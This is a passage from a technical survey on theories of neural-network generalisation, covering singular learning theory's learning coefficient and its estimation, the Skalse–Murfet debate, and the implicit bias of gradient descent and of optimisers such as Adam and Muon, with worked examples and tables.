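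*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) expresses λ in bits, as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when the allowed excess loss ε is halved. For a loss of w², halving ε narrows the interval of allowed weights by a factor of √2, which takes half a bit. For w⁴, it takes a quarter of a bit.

If the excess loss is a sum of d squares, one for each weight, λ is d/2, which gives the BIC penalty. If only d′ of the d directions affect the loss, λ is d′/2. λ does not depend on how steeply the loss rises in those directions. Replacing w² with 100w² makes the interval of weights with excess loss below ε ten times narrower at every ε, but this changes only the constant c. So λ differs from flatness measured by second derivatives. Murfet and colleagues regard 2λ as the meaningful count of effective parameters.

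Sometimes the directions cannot be counted this way. Levine's example is the loss a²b² on the square where a and b run from −1 to 1. The loss is zero on both axes, so the good weights form a thin cross around them. At ε = 10⁻⁸ the cross has an area of about 0.004. The good weights for the regular loss a² + b² form a disc of area 3 × 10⁻⁸, which is 130,000 times smaller. The cross has λ = 1/2 and m = 2, while the disc has λ = 1.

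The learning coefficient λ depends on the model, the prior and the true distribution together, not on a function alone. Suppose the data come from a network with three hidden units and the learner has four. Two of the learner's units can have the same incoming weights as one true unit, and outgoing weight can then move freely between them. Alternatively, the fourth unit can have zero outgoing weight, which leaves its incoming weights free. Neither freedom exists when the true distribution needs all four units, so a simpler truth gives a lower λ. Murfet and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with a small family of networks.

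### Free energy and expected error

The free energy of a region of weight space is the negative logarithm of its total posterior weight, before the division that makes all the probabilities add up to one:

F = −log ∫ e^(−n·Lₙ(w)) φ(w) dw

Here Lₙ is the average training loss, measured as negative log probability, φ is the prior, and the integral runs over the region. If one region's free energy is 1 lower than another's, its posterior probability is e (about 2.7) times as high.

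Watanabe's formula for a region around a solution with training loss L and learning coefficient λ is

F ≈ nL + λ log n

We can derive the second term with a rough argument. Weights with excess loss K make the n training examples less probable by a factor of about e^(−nK), so weights with K well above 1/n add little to the region's posterior weight. The prior probability of the others is about V(1/n), which is roughly c·n^(−λ) if m is 1. The region's posterior weight is then about e^(−nL) × c·n^(−λ), and its negative logarithm is nL + λ log n − log c. We can leave out log c because it doesn't grow with n. When m is above 1, the negative logarithm also includes a small correction of −(m − 1) log log n.

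The same coefficient sets the expected error of Bayesian prediction:

E[G] ≈ λ/n

G is the average extra log loss on new data from predicting with the posterior average instead of the true distribution. With λ = 50 and 10,000 training examples, the expected G is 0.005 per example. For a network with a million weights, setting λ to d/2 would give an expected G of 50, which is useless as a prediction. An overparameterised network can therefore generalise well in theory if its λ is far below half its number of weights.

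Both results need several assumptions. The excess loss must be an analytic function of the weights, which means that a power series describes it near every point. Networks with smooth units such as tanh satisfy this condition, but networks with ReLUs may not, because a ReLU has a corner at zero. The model must contain the true distribution exactly, and the loss must not vary too much from one example to another. The number of examples, n, must also be large while the network stays the same size. Watanabe later extended parts of the theory to models that don't contain the true distribution.

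The error formula also applies only to the posterior average. For the single most probable weight setting, Murfet and colleagues give an expected error of C/n, where C is generally larger than λ in a singular model. A single random draw from the posterior has an expected error of (λ + ν)/n, so a low λ alone doesn't guarantee that the draw will predict well. Here ν, the singular fluctuation, measures how much the log probability of each training example varies between draws. In regular models λ and ν are both d/2, so a single draw has twice the expected error of the posterior average. Test error also exceeds training error by about 2ν/n (Plummer, 2026, *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning*).

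### A trade-off between loss and degeneracy

The free energy formula has a term for fit and a term for degeneracy, which grow at different rates. If solution A has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 5, while solution B has a loss of 0.08 and λ = 20, then B fits better but A is more degenerate.

| Examples n | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Posterior favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 134.5 | 218.2 | A |
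| 6,000 | 643.5 | 654.0 | A |
| 7,000 | 744.3 | 737.1 | B |
| 10,000 | 1,046.1 | 984.2 | B |

The two are equal when 0.02n = 15 log n, at about 6,600 examples. Below that number, B's better fit doesn't make up for its higher λ. Above it, the fit term is larger, because n grows faster than log n.

At about 6,200 examples, A is a thousand times as probable as B, but by about 7,000, B is a thousand times as probable as A. Such an abrupt shift in the posterior is called a Bayesian phase transition. Nothing special happens to either solution at the threshold, and the loss surface hardly changes. Researchers also use "phase transition" for abrupt changes during a training run, but the free energy formula does not include training time, and SGD may or may not follow it.

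If the two losses are equal, no amount of data reverses the preference for the lower λ. With 10,000 examples, a difference of 15 in λ makes the more degenerate solution about 10^60 times as probable. Wang and Murfet use this principle, which Watanabe called internal model selection, to predict which of several perfectly fitting solutions the posterior will favour.

These calculations ignore the constant term −log c. If the constant for B's region is e^10 (about 22,000) times as large as A's, the switch comes at about 6,000 examples instead of 6,600. If the ratio is e^100, the learner favours B at every sample size and there is no transition. A ratio of e^100 is not extreme in a large network, because a difference of 0.01% per weight compounds to that over a million weights.

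The learning coefficient measures how quickly the volume of a region of solutions shrinks as the permitted error is reduced. The region's overall size affects only the constant term. Murfet therefore rejected the summary "the posterior favours the solutions that fill the most volume" in his reply to *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023).

A degenerate region can still be narrow. Suppose a regular region has excess loss w² and a degenerate one has 10¹²·w⁴. At ε = 0.01 the regular region is about 300 times as wide, and at ε = 10⁻⁸ it is still ten times as wide. The widths are equal at ε = 10⁻¹², and the degenerate region is wider only below that. A Bayesian learner would therefore need on the order of a trillion examples before the exponent mattered more than the size.

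In the experiments of Mingard and colleagues, a small change in the weights usually leaves every training label the same, so the weights that fit the training set fill a solid region. Under a fit-or-fail likelihood, the volume of fitting weights doesn't shrink to zero, so the exponent is zero. The volume each function occupies then separates the functions, and singular learning theory puts that volume in the constant. Mingard and colleagues' account and singular learning theory are both Bayesian and both involve volume, but evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

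### Estimating the coefficient of a trained network

For small models, mathematicians can calculate λ by hand with a method from algebraic geometry called resolution of singularities. For large networks, they have to estimate it by sampling. They usually estimate the local learning coefficient, which describes the region around one trained solution w*.

The standard estimator, from Edmund Lau and colleagues, uses a tempered posterior in which the data count for less than usual. The training loss gets a factor β = 1/log n, and an extra penalty keeps the samples near w*. The estimate is

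λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

The samples come from Langevin dynamics. The sampler starts at w*, and each step moves the weights a little down the gradient, pulls them slightly back towards w*, and adds random noise of equal strength in all directions. After many steps, one averages the loss over the weights visited. In a degenerate region the noise can push the weights a long way without raising the loss much, so the estimate is low.

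The formula is exact for simple losses. With excess loss w² and t = nβ, the samples are normally distributed with variance 1/(2t). Their average excess loss is also 1/(2t), and multiplying it by t gives 1/2. The same calculation for w⁴ gives 1/4. In practice, with 10,000 examples, nβ is about 1,086. If the loss is 0.050 at w* and averages 0.073 over the samples, the estimate is 1,086 × 0.023, or about 25.

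The large multiplier makes the method sensitive to small errors in the loss. In *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, Cai (2026) tested several estimators on the losses u² and u²v², which both have a true coefficient of 1/2. Cai set t to 10,000, the value for roughly 117,000 examples, and added small random errors to the loss readings, like those from small batches of data.

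The estimator gave 0.53 for u² and 0.40 for u²v² when it used the exact minimum loss and noise-free readings. It gave 11.0 for both when it used the lowest noisy reading as the minimum. The lowest of many noisy readings is almost always too low, and an error of 0.001 in the loss becomes an error of 10 after multiplication. The standard estimator avoids this mistake by using the loss at w*, but it still needs an accurate measurement there.

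Another method uses the variance of the loss over the samples and does not require a minimum. On the same tests it gave 6.8 and 6.7, inflated because noise in the loss measurements added to the variance. Cai's correction is to measure the loss several times at the same weights, estimate the noise from the differences between those measurements, and subtract its contribution to the variance. The corrected estimates were 0.58 and 0.43.

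Some of the error would remain even with better measurement. For u²v², the exact answer at this setting is 0.43 rather than 0.5, because the effect of the logarithm in the volume formula shrinks very slowly as t grows. Reducing the shortfall to 0.01 would require a t of about 10^41. The sampler's step size and the strength of the pull towards w* also affect the result.

On a real network the choice of method matters even more. Cai trained five small networks on MNIST and estimated the coefficient at several points in training, with these averages:

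| Method | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss minus loss at the current weights | −3,161 | 253 | 373 |
| Average loss minus lowest loss on the sampling path | 235 | 117 | 91 |
| Variance, uncorrected | 3,084 | 801 | 559 |
| Variance, with noise subtracted | 1,385 | 180 | 228 |

The negative value at epoch 1 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) comes from applying the standard estimator where the loss still slopes downhill. The sampler drifts to lower losses than at its starting point. A true learning coefficient cannot be negative, so this value reflects the slope rather than degeneracy.

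Even at epoch 100, the standard estimator and the corrected variance differ by more than half, although they should agree at a true minimum in the theory's limit. Between epochs 40 and 100, the estimates from two of the methods rise and those from two others fall. The size of the rise in the corrected variance depends on how tightly the sampler stays near w*, and is almost zero at the tightest setting.

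Cai's study is a single-author preprint covering one type of network on an easy task, so it cannot show how large the errors are elsewhere. But the sources of error it identifies are general, and they matter for published findings too. Two 2025 papers that Cai cites use such estimates to identify stages in the training of transformers, the networks behind language models, and to follow individual parts of them. Estimates for fully trained networks can still be useful for comparing networks measured in the same way, but their absolute values are much less trustworthy, as are estimates from early in training.

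### Whether realistic data sets are large enough

Even a well-measured estimate may not correspond to the λ in the theorem. Vaintrob, in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, accepts that the theorem holds for large enough data sets, but argues that realistic networks never have that much data. The theorem holds the number of weights fixed as n grows, whereas an overparameterised network typically has more weights than examples. In the worst case, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with some power of the number of weights.

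The limit is also sensitive to tiny changes in the loss. Suppose a small regular term turns the degenerate loss w⁴ into w⁴ + 10⁻⁶·w². For excess losses well above 10⁻¹², the loss still behaves like w⁴, and a sampler would measure a learning coefficient of about 1/4. Well below that, the w² term dominates, so the true coefficient is 1/2. For data sets of ordinary size, the relevant value is therefore about 1/4, rather than the theorem's λ of 1/2. Degeneracies that come from the architecture, such as the rescaling of ReLU weights, survive small changes of this kind, but those that depend on an exact match between the network and the data generally don't.

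Vaintrob's most detailed example is a two-layer linear network, which represents a target matrix as the product of two others. Theorists know the exact Bayesian answer for this network, so they can compare it with the prediction of singular learning theory. The prediction requires some of the target's singular values, which measure the strengths of its independent components, to be exactly zero, with a clear gap between them and the rest. In trained networks, the singular values instead fall off gradually. If the i-th value is i^(−0.4), a typical rate, the tenth is 0.40, the hundredth 0.16 and the thousandth 0.06, with no clear gap. Vaintrob reports that treating the small values as zero gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy, though he leaves out much of the calculation.

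His other example is a network that learns addition modulo a number, where sums wrap around as on a clock. Mean-field theory, a method from physics, predicts the posterior for this network, and experiments match the prediction. To a first approximation, each neuron adds a fixed, irrational amount to the measured coefficient, whereas λ in Watanabe's theorem is always rational.

Vaintrob still considers the estimate λ̂ useful. In work with Nina Panickssery, he found that it distinguished networks that had learned modular addition from networks that had memorised the answers. He regards it as a quantity from statistical physics, similar to a heat capacity, which need not come from a singularity. He also concedes that worst-case arguments are weak on their own, because approximations often work long before theory can guarantee that they will.

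Murfet says much the same about the limit. In the discussion of Skalse's essay, he called the validity of such approximations an empirical question and reported that the free energy formula had worked surprisingly well for small n in a toy model. He left open whether it gives useful information about large language models. Vaintrob's objection is about high dimensions, so success in a toy model with few weights doesn't answer it. The formula needs testing in networks with many weights and a known exact posterior.

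### What the theory explains about generalisation

Skalse objects that the theory shows only that a Bayesian learner favours functions with low learning coefficients in its own weight space, not that those are the functions we would want it to learn. This objection would remain even with unlimited data and perfect sampling. Skalse's example is a model with 15 weights that learns polynomials of degree four. The model satisfies the theory's assumptions, but its parameterisation gives a less plausible polynomial a lower learning coefficient than a more plausible one.

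Two weights are enough to produce the same effect. Let the output be

u·x² + (1 + v³)·x⁴

and let the only training example be input 1 with target 1. The function x² fits, with u = 1 and v = −1, and so does x⁴, with u = 0 and v = 0. Near v = 0 the cube hardly changes. To keep the coefficient of x⁴ within 0.001 of its correct value, v can be anywhere in an interval of width 0.2 around 0, but only in one of width 0.0007 around −1. With a flat prior, functions close to x⁴ are therefore about 300 times as probable as functions close to x². The learning coefficients are 2/3 for x⁴ and 1 for x².

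Most people would guess x² first. At input 2 it predicts 4, while the other function predicts 16. This model satisfies all of the theory's assumptions, and if the truth is x², the error still falls as 1/n once n is large. But the theorem does not rule out a bad preference while data are scarce, which is when a good preference matters most to a learner.

Skalse also points out that classical learning theory already guarantees good performance with infinite data for classes of limited capacity. This understates the λ/n result, which gives a specific rate that can be far smaller than a bound based on the number of weights. But the rate is a useful improvement only if λ is low for the functions that occur in practice, which the general theorem cannot establish.

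In his reply, Murfet separates two questions. The first is how a model with more parameters than data points can generalise at all, when the BIC seems to rule it out. He thinks the theory comes close to answering this, subject to doubts about the large-n limit, the technical assumptions and the difference between Bayesian learning and SGD. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise well on real data. He agrees with Skalse that the theory is far from answering this. Its results specific to neural networks cover only a few types, such as tanh networks, shallow ReLU networks and deep linear networks. He also accepts that some popular accounts let readers believe the theory was closer to an answer.

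He still defends the theory as progress on the second question. If λ and ν determine the error of a posterior draw, then explaining why networks generalise reduces to explaining why λ and ν are low for networks on natural data. Skalse agrees that this reduction is relevant and not trivial, but expects faster progress from studying the parameter-function map directly, as Valle Pérez and colleagues do.

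Part of the disagreement is about what "simple" means. Skalse wants it to mean something close to "has a short description", because he thinks most real problems have solutions that are simple in that sense. Murfet answers that λ is meant to measure how much more information it takes to improve an almost correct setting of the weights within a particular model, rather than the complexity of a function in isolation. The same function can therefore have a low λ in one architecture and a high λ in another. In the example with u and v, the theory correctly describes which solution the learner favours, but whether that preference is sensible depends on facts about the world that the theory doesn't include.

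Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected to a stronger claim in Skalse's essay, that the theory ignores the prior and the parameter-function map. He is right that both enter the definition of λ, so changing either can change its value. But this doesn't answer the main criticism. The definition applies to any map that meets the assumptions, good or bad, so someone still has to show that the maps of real networks give low values of λ to the right functions.

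Both sides expect that a low λ often goes with simplicity. Skalse calls his own polynomial example pathological, and thinks the two almost certainly go together in neural networks. The best argument for this is the network with a spare hidden unit. If a small network generated the data, a larger one can reproduce it in many redundant ways, so its λ is low. A commenter on the essay proposed this as the start of a proof that networks learn simple data more easily than complex data. Skalse replied that it assumes small networks are a good match for the processes that generate real data. That assumption may well be true, but it does not follow from the geometry of the loss.

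## The view that gradient descent itself selects simple solutions

The rival explanation attributes simplicity bias to the path that training takes. In the two-weight model, gradient descent from zero always ends at the least-norm solution, and since 2017 theorists have looked for similar rules in more complex models. Most of their results concern gradient flow, or gradient descent with small steps and no batch noise. In these settings, any preference among solutions that fit the data comes from the downhill direction, the layout of the weights and the starting point.

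### Margins on separable data

A linear classifier gives an input x the score w·x and answers with the score's sign. Let q be the size of the score, with a positive sign if the answer is right and a negative sign if it is wrong. The logistic loss, a standard loss for two classes, is log(1 + e^(−q)), which is close to e^(−q) when q is large. The data are linearly separable if some w classifies every training example correctly. Making such a w longer always lowers the loss, but no finite w brings it to zero, so gradient descent lengthens w without bound and only its direction can converge.

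Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the direction converges to the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training points. After t steps,

w(t) = ŵ log t + remainder

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every training example a q of at least 1. For almost all data sets the remainder stays bounded. The limit doesn't depend on the starting point, or on the step size as long as it is small enough.

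This happens because an example's effect on the weights is proportional to about e^(−q). If two examples have q equal to 1 and 2, the first has about 2.7 times the effect of the second. If w becomes ten times as long, q becomes 10 and 20, and the first has about 22,000 times the effect. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary, called support vectors, affect the direction of w. That direction then becomes a combination of support vectors with no negative coefficients, and for a linear classifier only the maximum-margin solution has that form.

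A case with two examples shows how slow this is. The positive example is at (1, 0) and the negative one is at (0, −2), so their values of q are w₁ and 2w₂. Any w with both weights positive classifies them correctly. The maximum-margin direction is (1, 0.5), which leaves each example 0.89 from the boundary. With e^(−q) as the loss, gradient flow from zero has the exact solution w₁ = log(1 + t) and w₂ = ½ log(1 + 4t).

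| Time t | Loss | w₂/w₁ (limit 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.115 | 0.774 |
| 1,000 | 0.00125 | 0.600 |
| 10⁶ | 0.00000125 | 0.550 |
| 10¹² | 1.25 × 10⁻¹² | 0.525 |

Between the second row and the third, the loss falls a thousandfold while the error in the direction only halves. Soudry and colleagues proved that, in general, the loss falls as 1/t, but the distance to the maximum-margin direction usually falls only as 1/log t. For comparison, a random draw from the posterior, given a Gaussian prior and a fit-or-fail likelihood, would be equally likely to point in any direction between the two axes.

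The theorem also explains why the loss on new data can rise while the classifier improves. As w gets longer, every example that it still misclassifies costs more, even if there are fewer of them. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR10 and saw both effects:

| Epoch | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
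| 400 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

They present this as a reason to keep training after the network fits its data. But nearly all the gain came before epoch 400, and the next 3,600 epochs reduced the error by only 0.2 percentage points. If margins account for good predictions, the margins reached early must be large enough. Vardi cites a theorem by Ohad Shamir showing that, long before a linear classifier's direction converges, its margin is large enough on enough of the data for it to predict well.

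The result depends on the shape of the loss. Losses that fall off as a power of q, instead of exponentially, generally lead to other directions.

### Margins in deep networks

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the theorem to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^k for some fixed k. A ReLU network without constant offsets is homogeneous, and k is its number of layers. Scaling up the weights raises every score without changing any answer, so Lyu and Li define the normalised margin as the smallest q in the training set divided by the kth power of the weights' length.

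They replace the smallest q with a smooth approximation. If the loss is the sum of e^(−q) over the training examples, the smoothed margin is

log(1/loss) / (length of the weights)^k

Once the loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly, the smoothed margin never decreases under gradient flow. The proof splits the motion of the weights into changes in length and changes in direction. Lengthening alone cannot lower the smoothed margin, and any change of direction raises it. As the loss goes to zero, the smoothed margin approaches the exact margin.

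The direction converges to a KKT point of the margin problem, which is the counterpart of a zero-slope point for problems with constraints. This point must be the maximum in a linear classifier, but in a deep network it may not even be a local maximum. Lyu and Li point out that one can easily construct deep-network cases where gradient descent does not reach the largest margin.

The theorem for ReLU networks also assumes infinitely small steps, because the proof for finite steps requires a smooth network. Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST for 10,000 epochs at a constant step size, and its normalised margin reached only about 0.00018. When they increased the step size as the loss fell, the margin reached 0.0012, with a loss below 10^−800. Practical networks aren't trained to such a low loss, so ordinary training can stop far from the limit in the theorem.

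In a 2022 survey, Vardi listed non-homogeneous networks as poorly understood. These include networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and are standard in large models. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) covers many of them. It proves that the normalised margin rises almost steadily and that the direction of the weights converges to a KKT point, if the network is close to homogeneous and separates the data strongly enough. This relaxes an important restriction on the architecture, but the result still concerns a KKT point in the limit of endless training.

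Favouring a large margin relative to the length of the weights can also lead to different classifiers in different architectures. Linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear units, are an example. As Vardi explains, a fully connected linear network ends at the same maximum-margin classifier as a single layer. If each layer only multiplies each input by a separate weight, training instead favours sparse classifiers, in which most of the combined weights are near zero. Both networks can compute the same functions, so the bias depends on both gradient descent and the architecture.

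### Matrix factorisation and low rank

Matrix factorisation lets theorists study several layers in a regression problem, where the loss can reach zero at finite weights. The task is to recover a hidden matrix from some of its entries, or from known weighted sums of them. With few measurements, many matrices fit the data. One can fit a matrix W directly, or write it as a product W₂W₁ and run descent on the two factors, which amounts to training a two-layer linear network. The factors are large enough for their product to be any matrix, so factorising does not exclude any solution.

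Factoring W nevertheless changes which solution descent finds. When descent starts from zero and works on W directly, it finds the solution with the smallest sum of squares, which fills every missing entry with zero. In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) instead used the product of a 50-by-50 matrix U and its transpose. They took 300 measurements of a hidden rank-2 matrix, far fewer than the 1,275 free entries of a symmetric matrix of that size. Descent on U recovered the hidden matrix well when it started near zero and took small steps.

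Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that gradient descent on the factors, from an infinitely small start, finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. They proved this for measurement matrices that commute, meaning that their product is the same in either order. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, while the rank is the number of nonzero singular values. A low nuclear norm often goes with a low rank, but not always. In the earlier example, with 1 and 3 in the top row and 3 at the lower left, setting the missing entry to 1 gives the smallest nuclear norm, while setting it to 9 gives the smallest rank.

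Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, tested the conjecture by completing random 100-by-100 matrices of rank 5 and 10. Gradient descent approached the smallest nuclear norm when many entries were known. When few were known, it found matrices with a larger nuclear norm but a lower effective rank, a measure that discounts very small singular values. Products of three or four matrices recovered the hidden matrix better than products of two. Arora and colleagues also showed that the proof for commuting measurements gives the same nuclear-norm answer at every depth, so it cannot explain why the deeper products did better.

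They found a better explanation in how the singular values grow. With N factors, the growth rate of a singular value s is proportional to

s^(2 − 2/N) × (how strongly the data pull on that component)

At depth 1 the exponent is zero, so a component's size has no effect on its growth. At depth 2 the exponent is 1, so large components grow faster than small ones. This advantage increases further at greater depths.

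Suppose the data pull on one component twice as strongly as on another, both start at the same size, and the pulls stay constant. The table gives the size of the weaker component when the stronger one reaches 1.

| Depth | Both start at 0.01 | Both start at 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.000008 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.000004 |

A deep factorisation with a small initialisation thus learns one component while the others remain almost at zero. In real training, the pulls change as the loss falls. If the components that have already grown can fit the data, the loss goes to zero, the pull on the rest disappears, and they stay small. The resulting matrix has nearly minimal rank, although neither the loss nor the size of the factors requires low rank.

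This only works from a small start. At depth 2, a start of 0.01 leaves the weaker component at a tenth of the stronger one's size, so the solution is not low-rank. The process is also greedy. It adds components in order of how strongly the data pull on them, which need not lead to the lowest possible rank. According to Vardi, *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020) refuted the nuclear-norm conjecture. It also gave evidence that gradient descent from an infinitely small start is equivalent to Greedy Low-Rank Learning, which raises the rank step by step.

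In 2020 Noam Razin and Nadav Cohen found matrix completion problems in which no norm describes gradient descent's preference because, as Vardi reports, the weights can diverge to infinity instead of converging to a solution of finite norm.

A two-by-two matrix shows how. Let the known entries be 1 at the upper right, 1 at the lower left and 0 at the lower right, and let the upper-left entry x be missing. Every exact solution has determinant −1. When gradient flow starts from balanced factors at depth 2 or more, a singular value changes more slowly the smaller it is, so it cannot cross zero. The determinant therefore keeps its sign. If it starts positive, descent can approach the known entries but never match them exactly. For instance, if the lower-right entry is 0.01 instead of 0, x must exceed about 100 to keep the determinant positive, and as the error shrinks toward zero, x must grow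 without limit.

Every norm of this matrix goes to infinity, so gradient descent is not minimising any of them. But the matrix's second singular value goes to zero, so it approaches rank 1. Razin and Cohen concluded that rank is a better description of what descent minimises than any norm.

Matrix factorisation also gives the sharpest contrast between gradient descent and random draws. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that random draws that fit the training data generalise worse than gradient descent when the factors are wide enough.

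### How the starting scale changes the result

The two-weight model shows the same effect without matrices. The constraint is still w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, but we now write each weight as a difference of squares, wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ². The new model can represent exactly the same functions as before. If every u and v starts at the same value α, both weights start at zero, so the starting function doesn't depend on α.

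Gradient flow now changes each u and v at a rate proportional to its own size. The second input is twice the first, so the data pull twice as hard on u₂ as on u₁. Solving the equations gives

w₁ = 2α² sinh(2s) and w₂ = 2α² sinh(4s)

where sinh(z) is (e^z − e^(−z))/2 and s grows during training until the constraint holds. For small z, sinh(z) is close to z, so a large α, which needs only a small s, gives w₂ = 2w₁. A tiny α needs a large s, and then the second exponential dwarfs the first. The end points are:

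| Starting value α | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 1 | 0.925 | 2.038 |
| 0.1 | 0.155 | 2.422 |
| 0.01 | 0.016 | 2.492 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 2.499 |

Large initial weights lead to (1, 2), the solution with the smallest sum of squares, as in the original model. Tiny initial weights lead to (0, 2.5), which has the smallest sum of absolute values and uses only one input. Gunasekar and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for weights written as squares, and Vardi describes the full transition for weights written as differences of squares.

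Neither end point is inherently better. If the true relation is (5, 0), training from the tiny start gives a solution as sparse as the truth, but its prediction for the input (1, 0) is even worse than the one from the large start.

The two ends of the table illustrate two training regimes. With α = 10, u₂ goes from 10 to 10.05. Such small relative changes hardly alter how the output responds to each parameter, so the model behaves as if it were linear in its parameters. This is called lazy training, or the kernel regime. With α = 0.001, u₂ grows by a factor of about 1,600, and the model's response to the second input changes completely. In a network, changes of this size in the hidden layers alter the features, so this is called the feature-learning or rich regime.

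Theorists understand lazy training best, because a fixed kernel, the neural tangent kernel, describes it. This kernel leaves out feature learning, as does the Gaussian-process approximation of the posterior, so a mismatch between the kernel and a trained network does not show that gradient descent fails to match that network.

The starting scale also matters for classification, even though the limits in the margin theorems don't depend on it. Vardi describes work on linear networks in which each layer only rescales the inputs. If training stops at a fixed loss such as 10⁻¹⁰, a large enough starting scale gives the lazy solution instead of the sparse one that training forever would reach. Since real training runs always stop, the starting scale can determine which theorem is relevant to them.

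However, random draws can also favour the sparse solution, so reaching it by descent is not evidence for descent over random draws. If each u and v has a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 0.1, the prior probability of a weight w falls roughly as e^(−|w|/0.02). This strongly favours a small sum of absolute values, so most posterior draws also lie close to (0, 2.5). With standard deviation 10, the prior is nearly flat over this range, and draws that fit the data typically have weights in the tens or hundreds. Descent from α = 10 reaches (1, 2) because u and v start out exactly equal, which would not happen with a random start. A fair comparison of the two rules has to use the same scale and the same kind of start for both.

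### Different optimisers, different solutions

If descent does the selecting, changing the optimiser should change the solution. In the original two-weight model it does. Sign descent moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of each slope. Coordinate descent moves only the weight with the steepest slope. From zero, with small steps, they end at different points on the solution line:

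| Method | Direction of movement | End point | Quantity the end point minimises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | Sum of squares |
| Sign descent | (1, 1) | (1.67, 1.67) | Largest absolute weight |
| Coordinate descent | (0, 1) | (0, 2.5) | Sum of absolute values |

Adam behaves like sign descent here. It divides a running average of each weight's slope by a running estimate of that slope's typical size. The second slope is always twice the first, so the division makes both steps equal.

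The same pattern appears in linear classification. Gradient descent maximises the margin relative to the ordinary length of the weight vector, and coordinate descent maximises it relative to the sum of the weights' absolute values. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 proof that Adam converges to the solution that maximises the margin relative to the largest absolute weight. Soudry and colleagues had already found that, on a small data set, gradient descent approached the maximum-margin solution for ordinary length, while Adam still missed it after two million epochs.

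The results for networks are less consistent. Vasudeva and colleagues also cite a 2021 result in which RMSprop, a close relative of Adam, has the same type of margin limit as gradient descent. Such a difference can come from a small constant that practical versions of these optimisers add to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. Once the slopes are much smaller than this constant, the divisor is about the same for every weight, and the method behaves much like gradient descent. Vasudeva and colleagues set the constant to zero in their proofs.

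Muon, a newer optimiser that DeepSeek used to train its V4 model, treats each layer's weights as a matrix. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, explain that it is designed to set all the non-zero singular values of the update to 1. If SGD's update has singular values 4 and 0.1, SGD moves the weights 40 times as far along the first component as along the second, whereas Muon moves them equally far along both.

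Among all updates whose largest singular value, or spectral norm, is at most 1, this one lowers the loss fastest for a small step. The spectral norm is therefore the natural measure of an update's size for Muon, as ordinary length is for gradient descent. This argument covers a simplified Muon without momentum, the running average of past gradients that the real optimiser uses.

Equal movement removes the one-by-one learning that produces low rank. Dragutinović and colleagues report, crediting earlier work, that all components grow at the same speed when a simplified Muon trains a two-layer linear network. The simplified Muon learns a component of strength s in time proportional to √s, while gradient descent takes time proportional to 1/s to start learning each new component. If the strengths are 4 and 1, gradient descent takes four times as long to start learning the weaker component as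 the stronger one, while the simplified Muon finishes learning the weaker one in half the time.

Vasudeva and colleagues compared gradient descent with Adam on points in a plane. One class formed a cloud on the left, and the other formed two clouds, at the upper and lower right. The most accurate boundary bends around the left cloud. In a two-layer ReLU network, gradient descent learned a straight boundary that used only the horizontal coordinate, while Adam learned a bent one. They proved this difference for gradient flow and sign descent under simplifying assumptions, including unlimited data, fixed output weights and a linear loss. With 5,000 examples and a standard loss, Adam's test accuracy was only 0.32 percentage points higher.

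The gap between optimisers was much larger when a simple cue stopped working. Networks learned to tell the digit 0 from the digits 1 and 2 in images with a red patch on every 0 and a green patch on the others. The test images had the colours swapped. Networks trained with SGD scored 66.6% on them, and those trained with Adam scored 86%. The SGD networks agreed with a linear model on 95.5% of test images, and the Adam networks on 84%. This is consistent with the small differences between optimisers that Mingard and colleagues found on MNIST, because two networks can agree on images like the training images and still rely on different cues.

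Adam's network also had larger margins on most training images, even though the best-known margin theorem is about gradient descent. This is possible because, for networks, the theorem guarantees only convergence to a KKT point in the limit. In this experiment, then, the simpler network did not come from the optimiser that gave larger margins.

Dragutinović and colleagues found that SGD's preference for simple functions can help or hurt its ability to ignore a misleading cue, depending on the cue. They added to each MNIST training image a single pixel whose position revealed the digit, then tested on ordinary images. When the pixel was faint, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon, because it learned the digit's shape first and the pixel much later. When the pixel was bright, SGD learned the pixel first and Muon did better. Both studies found that SGD has the stronger preference for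 the dominant feature, but which feature is dominant depends on the data.

Dragutinović and colleagues also built tasks in which the simple solution is the one that generalises. In one, a linear network connects seven input codes to seven output channels through a shared layer. Every combination of code and channel uses the same underlying mapping of four numbers. Training covers 14 of the 49 combinations, and the shared layer is large enough for the network to memorise each one separately.

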